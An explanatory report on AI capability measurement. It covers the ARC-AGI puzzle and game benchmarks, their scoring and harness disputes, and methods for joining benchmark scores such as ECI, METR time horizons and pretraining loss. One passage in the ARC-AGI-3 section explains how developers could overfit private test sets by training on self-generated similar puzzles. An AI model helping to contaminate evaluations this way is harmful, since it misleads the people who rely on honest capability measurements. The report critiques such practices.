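Most people can solve this puzzle without any training because they already understand inside and outside. The design is a weaker control for AI models, because it limits the knowledge a puzzle requires but not what a model has learned in training, which may have included thousands of similar puzzles.

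### From brute force to o3

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples, and it had no general method of reasoning. Larger language models barely helped over the next few years. In the 2024 contest, the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

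In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test, which used 100 private and 400 public puzzles and ran o3 at two levels of computing power. On the private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher one.

Human scores depend on who took the test. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Although the puzzle sets differ, o3 had probably passed the average online worker but was still behind the two testers.

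The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this result marked the arrival of "fluid intelligence" in AI, meaning the ability to reason about new problems, and that no other benchmark identified the change so precisely. The test's makers have an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. Years of growth in training data and model size had raised the score only a little, while reasoning at test time raised it a great deal.

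ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 that March. It kept the grids but made the rules harder, often by combining several in one puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Language models without reasoning scored 0%. OpenAI's public release of o3 scored 3%, while people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

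This version stayed difficult for little more than a year. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq had reached 54%, at about $30 per puzzle, with a harness that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. By then ARC-AGI-1 could no longer separate the leaders. Ten entries in *Results*, ARC Prize's table of scores, are tied at 98.5%.

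### A new form of overfitting

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern behind them. Private test sets normally expose this, but Chollet and his co-authors argue that these sets no longer protect enough against overfitting by models that can reason.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could get round a private test set. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, which is easy because each puzzle has a definite solution. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. After that, most private puzzles will be similar to ones the model has already practised, even though nobody has leaked them. In Chollet's terms, the model has gained a lot of experience before the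 test starts, and the score does not account for it.

The evidence that something like this had happened came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Puzzle files store colours as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt included neither the benchmark's name nor which number stood for which colour. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which is the standard ARC-AGI colour code.

This is good evidence that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because ARC Prize publishes hundreds of puzzles for people to train on. It does not show that Google generated more puzzles, or how much the familiarity raised Gemini's score. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure its effect. In response, they made the next version's private tasks different in kind from the public ones.

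### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. ARC Prize published 25 as a demonstration and keeps the rest in two private sets of 55 games each. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and reserves the other for its own contest. Games in the semi-private set could leak because testing sends them through the developers' servers.

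The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal, so it has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

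ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how two models played the benchmark's games. In one game, a key press moves a blue object three cells left and an orange one three cells right. Claude Opus 4.8 stated this mirror rule by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, needed 136 actions and never stated the rule. In another game, Opus 4.8 completed three levels, then took about 490 actions on the fourth while switching between five theories that contradicted one another.

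The designers took several steps to prevent shortcuts. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Apart from introductory levels, they rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. This test is a practical application of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

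### The action-efficiency score

The score is based on the number of actions a player takes to finish a level the first time it sees the game. An action is a move that the game receives. Reasoning, notes and calls to other software don't count, so a model can think for an hour between two moves without lowering its score.

For each level, the score compares the AI system with a human baseline:

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

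Here a is the number of actions the AI system took, and h is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. If the system does not complete the level, S is zero. (The equation printed in the paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text says that a level score cannot exceed 115%.)

Suppose the median person finishes a level in 20 actions. A system that also takes 20 scores 100%. One that takes 40 has an efficiency of one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%. One that takes 16 would get 156%, but the limit reduces this to 115%. ARC Prize stops a run after five times the human number of actions, here 100, when the score would be only 4%. Squaring makes it hard to score well by trying things at random.

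Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 15. If a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A second limit stops a system from making up for missing levels by being very quick on the others. A system that completes only the first four levels cannot score more than 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

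This score is closer to Chollet's definition than the percentage of grid puzzles solved is, because it measures how much experience the player needed with a new game. But it covers only experience during the test, so it would leave out any training a developer gave a model beforehand, even on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize says it tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, but it has no access to the developers' training data.

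### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is based on a study in which 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games (a later release of the data counts 458 participants). They attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and received at least $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt per game, with no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

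So the 100% means that each game could be finished by at least one person, not that the people tested averaged 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, of the 25 public games, the easiest was finished by all ten people who tried it and the hardest by only two out of 14. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48% under the official formula. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a low human figure, but its estimate is consistent with the completion counts.

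The baseline also leaves out the people who failed. If three out of ten people complete a level, h is the median of those three. *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to produce a striking result. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, since the selection of games and the choice of baseline both guarantee a human score of 100%. The post also says the score is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human. That is less fair, because the baseline is the median finisher and a system that takes 1.4 times as many actions still gets about half the credit.

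At launch, the human baseline, h, was the second-best human result. ARC Prize switched to the median in April after finding that luck could decide who came second on some levels. It says the change raised scores only slightly. The choice of baseline also did not create the gap between people and machines. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games, about a tenth of OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

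A percentile would have been easier to interpret. ARC Prize has the records to calculate what share of its testers a model outperforms, which is the comparison Burnell and colleagues recommend.

### From below 1% to 100%

The four frontier models in the launch results scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on the semi-private games. Two newer models were still below 1% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly:

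| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | 0.50% | Standard |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
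| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

Some of the early figures may be a little low. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to run that model only at its "high" setting, not its maximum. In June, ARC Prize found that its prompt had led the GPT and Gemini models to reply with an action and no notes, which left them with less to remember. It changed the prompt but did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. These problems could hardly explain a rise from 0.5% to nearly 100%.

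The differences among the November scores mean very little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points. The benchmark had saturated less than eight months after its release.

Smaller models and many open ones, whose weights anyone can download, scored far below the leaders. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. Size and openness were not the only factors, since xAI's Grok 4.7 scored only 10.05% in September.

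Some of these models do well on the older puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and DeepSeek's model 78.1%, both higher than any commercial model's score in 2025. The gap between their puzzle and game scores may come from the overfitting that Chollet and his co-authors describe, since developers had more than a year to train on grid puzzles and only months to train on games. Another possible explanation is that long games require a kind of memory and planning that single puzzles don't. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and some of the gap may come from the harness.

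### Two harnesses

In July, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 frames at most.

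OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much text.

In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers reported them along with the cost.

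By September, ARC Prize had adopted both approaches. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction.

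Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The harness affected its score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both, Astra used about half as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, in the Provider Adapter.

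ARC Prize says it keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because a future AGI ought to be able to win these games with only its own notes. An earlier experiment shows why testers distrust elaborate harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the harness's designers.

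That argument does not apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for the games. The case for it is that people use the models with these settings, and that OpenAI trained Astra to rely on its earlier reasoning. It also allows a fairer comparison with the human testers, who had no scratch pad but could remember their thinking from earlier moves. The disadvantage is that ARC Prize and other outsiders can't see the reasoning the model carries from one turn to the next.

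The Standard harness is therefore better for comparing models with one another, although it puts models that depend on retained reasoning at a disadvantage. The Provider Adapter is better for judging whether an AI system can learn these games as quickly as a person. Nobody should compare scores across the two. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when Astra's comparable score was 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score from two months earlier.

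Readers could make the same mistake with ARC Prize's own results table. It has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness, even though ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label results clearly. Astra's score of 99.95% must come from the Provider Adapter, while the July scores come from the Standard harness. The November scores are so close to 100% that they probably come from the Provider Adapter too. If the smaller models ran in the Standard harness, part of their deficit is due to different memory settings.

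### The $10,000 limit

The testing policy also limits the cost of each run on the semi-private games to $10,000. The limit was already in force in June, when Opus 4.8 exceeded it and ARC Prize announced a strict maximum for each game. The rule was still in the policy in November, and ARC Prize stated on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the leaderboard showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

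All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded this limit. Each run cost between $17,332 and $23,457 in the Provider Adapter and between $26,098 and $49,791 in the Standard harness, for a total of about $360,000 at retail prices. ARC Prize published these costs, but its report on Astra doesn't mention the limit or explain the exception.

If a spending limit cut short the games of earlier models but not Astra's, part of the increase in scores reflects a larger budget. The published scores don't show how much. The larger budget is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because a model that has not understood a game usually wastes extra actions, and the five-times limit on actions would soon stop it anyway.

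The score also leaves out cost. Astra needed less experience than people did, but its 99.9% run works out at about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to remain less action-efficient than people, because a model might finish a game only after far more exploration. But at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It took notes on each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compact algebra it made up as it played. ARC Prize concluded that current models tend either not to understand a game at all or, once they do, to play it about as efficiently as people.

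ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, and meaningful progress towards generalization. It did not call Astra AGI, and had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the test is narrow. Every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and an outcome that depends only on the player's moves, all of which are mostly missing from real life.

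A critic could say that ARC Prize moves the target whenever a model hits it. Chollet's answer, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, no single benchmark can establish AGI, and each can only identify a remaining gap. The position is consistent, but it makes AGI depend partly on how inventive the test designers are, since they could fail to find a gap that still exists.

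ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors. The earlier versions used grid puzzles and simple games, which ordinary people can solve. Few people produce important inventions, so ten members of the public in a testing centre could not supply the baseline for such tests.

In March, Knoop spoke of releasing a new version of ARC-AGI each year up to a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). By April, the foundation was advertising for an engineer to work on ARC-AGI-4, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced a design or release date for that version.

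## Can scores from different benchmarks be joined into one measure of progress?

FrontierMath Tier 4, the mathematics test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, could distinguish between the best models for little more than a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built it with money from OpenAI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

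These two scores are a poor basis for a long trend. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better they are than Astra. Models from 2022 and 2023 would all have scored about zero, so the test cannot show how far apart they were. Epoch AI also revised the tier between the two dates, so the scores come from slightly different tests. A chart covering ten years would have to combine many such benchmarks, and a score of 60% on one has no fixed relation to 60% on another.

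Researchers have tried to get around this in three ways. Some have estimated each test's difficulty from the scores of models that took several tests. Others have measured difficulty by how long the tasks take people, or have measured how well a model predicts text instead of using tasks.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Exam boards have a similar problem when candidates sit different papers. They usually solve it with item response theory, which puts candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that in the theory's simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. A fuller version sets a minimum chance of a right answer to account for guessing, which matters in multiple-choice tests.

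Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks, a method known as benchmark stitching. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, s is the model's expected score, from 0 to 1, and C is its capability. D is the difficulty of the benchmark, defined as the capability a model needs to score 50%, and α is how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

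Take an invented case with two tests and three models, only one of which took both tests:

| Model | Test A | Test B | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| New | not taken | 50% | 4.4 |

Suppose α is 1 for both tests, and set the difficulty of Test A to zero, since the scale has no natural starting point. Old scores 50% on Test A, so its capability is also zero. Middle scores 90% on Test A, which puts its capability ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 units above that test's difficulty, and 10% on Test B, which puts its capability 2.2 units below that test's difficulty. Test B therefore has a difficulty of 4.4. New scores 50% on Test B, so its capability is also 4.4. Old and New never took the same test, yet the formula puts New 4.4 units ahead of Old and predicts that New would score about 99% on Test A.

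These estimates depend on Middle, the only model that took both tests. If contamination had raised Middle's score on Test A to 95%, New's estimated capability would be 5.1. One shared model is also not enough to determine how steep the curves are. If the steepness, α, were 2 for Test B, New's estimated capability would be 3.3. New is ahead of Old in every case, but the size of its lead varies by more than half.

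With dozens of models and tests, no single link matters this much, but some weaknesses remain. Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect count it twice. Scores near the maximum are also a poor measure of capability. When α is 1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.04 units, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.70, so a few errors in the answer key can greatly change the estimated capability of a model whose only scores are that high.

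Analysts mostly use the index to ask whether progress is speeding up. In 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, the best ECI score began rising roughly twice as fast. The blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the change came from a speed-up at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the two speed-ups do not amount to a fourfold acceleration.

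METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measured the second speed-up on AECI, Anthropic's own index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance had probably caused much of the gain but lacked decisive evidence. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic may simply have got its boost a year after OpenAI did, from large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The index is consistent with both explanations.

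Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. An index built mainly from checkable tasks will tend to rise faster than one that gives equal weight to everything people do.

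### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's own measure takes the difficulty of a task from people instead of from other models' scores. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits another logistic curve:

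P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂H − log₂t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, H is its horizon, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 will succeed on about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which many users would care about more, is only about 12 minutes. Horizons are measured in the time people take, and the model itself may take much less.

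In the original paper, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR then enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, for largely the same models. The estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

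Costa compared the two versions using the seven systems from a selected sample that had results on both. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing 165 days by 1.2 gives about 137 days, so the change of scale can account for most of the apparent speed-up.

The new tasks did not stay hard for long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

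METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

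Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure should not be applied to such tasks.

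Comparing the new doubling time with the older ones is also risky. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, whereas the January version gave 89 days for models since 2024. This difference is not evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks and probably the models differ. Forecasts are hard to check for the same reason. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March considered this much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast but does not confirm it, because it comes from harder tasks than the ones Cotra was forecasting.

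*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally would shift every model's horizon together without changing the doubling time. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, and outsiders don't have the data to check this.

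Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, this was roughly true for most task lengths, but between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Some of the doublings on METR's chart therefore required much less improvement than others. Going from three to 30 minutes was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

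Errors can grow when people join two of these measures. Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons for models that METR has not tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such conversions with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, and part may arise because office work has vaguer goals than a benchmark. The ratios do not separate the two causes, but they are a good reason not to read a converted horizon as a forecast of what a model can do at work.

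### Measuring prediction instead of tasks

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text, and later training, including reinforcement learning, teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

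L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because writers can often choose among several next words. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt loss as a common standard, partly to agree on safety limits. He gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%.

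This measure avoids several problems with benchmarks. It needs no harness, judge or human baseline, and one fixed text can be used to compare models whose abilities differ too much for a single exam to suit them all. OpenAI used code from its private codebase, which it kept out of training. The idea is close to Mahoney's text-compression test.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

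gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic reading of the same numbers, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. Greg Brockman had described the model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the factor of seven compares a stalled period with a period of catching up. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and the 0.76 model, the loss fell by 0.15, or roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

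The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI concedes its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so loss per token is not comparable across the change unless OpenAI corrected for it, although loss per character would be.

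More basically, the measure leaves out everything after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a clearer example. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149, apparently on the ECI scale. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

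On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer also published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Until both companies test on the same text, outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. A level of loss also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

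### How much data there is to join

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones but found that the public record could not support the forecast. The resulting audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open. Costa recorded releases, test results, corrections and benchmark changes as 144 dated and sourced events, then checked whether the same systems had both kinds of data that a forecast would need.

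Costa found estimates of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 open systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A plot of capability against compute would therefore cover only seven mostly older models, and the missing ones might not fit the same line.

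The evidence also comes from few sources. Of 71 quantitative events, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme and only six from peer-reviewed publications. Costa calculates that this is as diverse as 1.85 sources that contributed equally. If METR's tasks favour certain models, that bias affects nearly three quarters of the record.

Costa selected this sample and describes it as an audit, not a census, and the percentages depend on how events are counted. The 52 METR events appear to be two figures, the 50% and 80% horizons, for each of the 26 systems. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%. The number of systems with both measurements would still be only seven, although a larger sample could include a few more.

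Costa also tested how much a join depends on the way scores are converted, using six models scored on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores converted to log-odds, as in the ECI formula, a gain on MMLU went with an almost equal gain on MMLU-Pro (a slope of 0.98). The slope was 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. Six or seven models scored on both tests are enough to reliably detect a distortion only if it is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would require 23 to 31 such models.

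### The problem of units

Even with complete data, we would need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement to say that progress is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter, and argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Lewis accepts that scores usually put models in the right order. But a small increase in score may be a huge gain in ability or a trivial one, depending on where on the test it falls.

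The mix of easy and hard problems in a test can change the trend in its scores. In an invented example, three models come out a year apart. The first solves only easy problems, the second solves easy and medium ones, and the third solves everything. On a test with 60 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard problems, they score 60%, 80% and 100%, and progress looks steady. On a test with 20 easy, 20 medium and 60 hard problems, the same models score 20%, 40% and 100%, and progress seems to accelerate. With 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard problems, they score 20%, 80% and 100%, and progress seems to slow down.

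GPT-5 scored 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which means it earned 57 of the 100 points on one list. This does not mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. Measuring that would require equal steps, a starting point and an agreed destination, which the score has only by convention. The remaining 43 points could take one year or twenty.

One possible reply from people who build indices is that their units have a meaning, though a limited one. On the ECI curve, when α is 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7, whatever its starting point. Differences on the scale can therefore be read as changes in the odds of success, but only on the kinds of tests that went into the index.

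They can also point out that difficulty estimates are quite stable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions in ten benchmarks, mainly of mathematics and programming, from the results of 12 models, then repeated the analysis with each model left out in turn. The average correlation between the original and new estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This suggests that no single odd model distorts the scale much, but all 12 could still share the same strengths. Even if the estimates are stable, equal steps on the scale may not represent equal increases in difficulty.

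The best reply is that a sudden change in a trend shows up on any smooth scale. Suppose a trend suddenly becomes twice as steep. Switching to any other smooth scale stretches the line just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the new slope is still twice the old one at that point. Without natural units, a claim about gradual acceleration over several years cannot be sound, but a claim about a sharp break can be, provided there are enough models close to the date of the break to show that it was sharp.

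By the same reasoning, if pretraining loss and the ECI both smoothly tracked a single underlying ability, a sharp break in one would appear in the other. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR looked into this kind of mismatch. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so better prediction does not improve results equally. This is only a hypothesis, and noise in the indices could hide a break. For now, whether AI progress sped up in 2026 depends on the measure one chooses.

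### Comparisons that do not need a common scale

Comparing models by rank is safest. If one model beats another on most tests, under the same harness and by more than the margin of error, it is very probably more capable at that kind of work. In the stitching example, New ranked above Old under every assumption, although its lead ranged from 3.3 to 5.1 units. Rank is less clear when models have different strengths, because it then depends on which tests are chosen.

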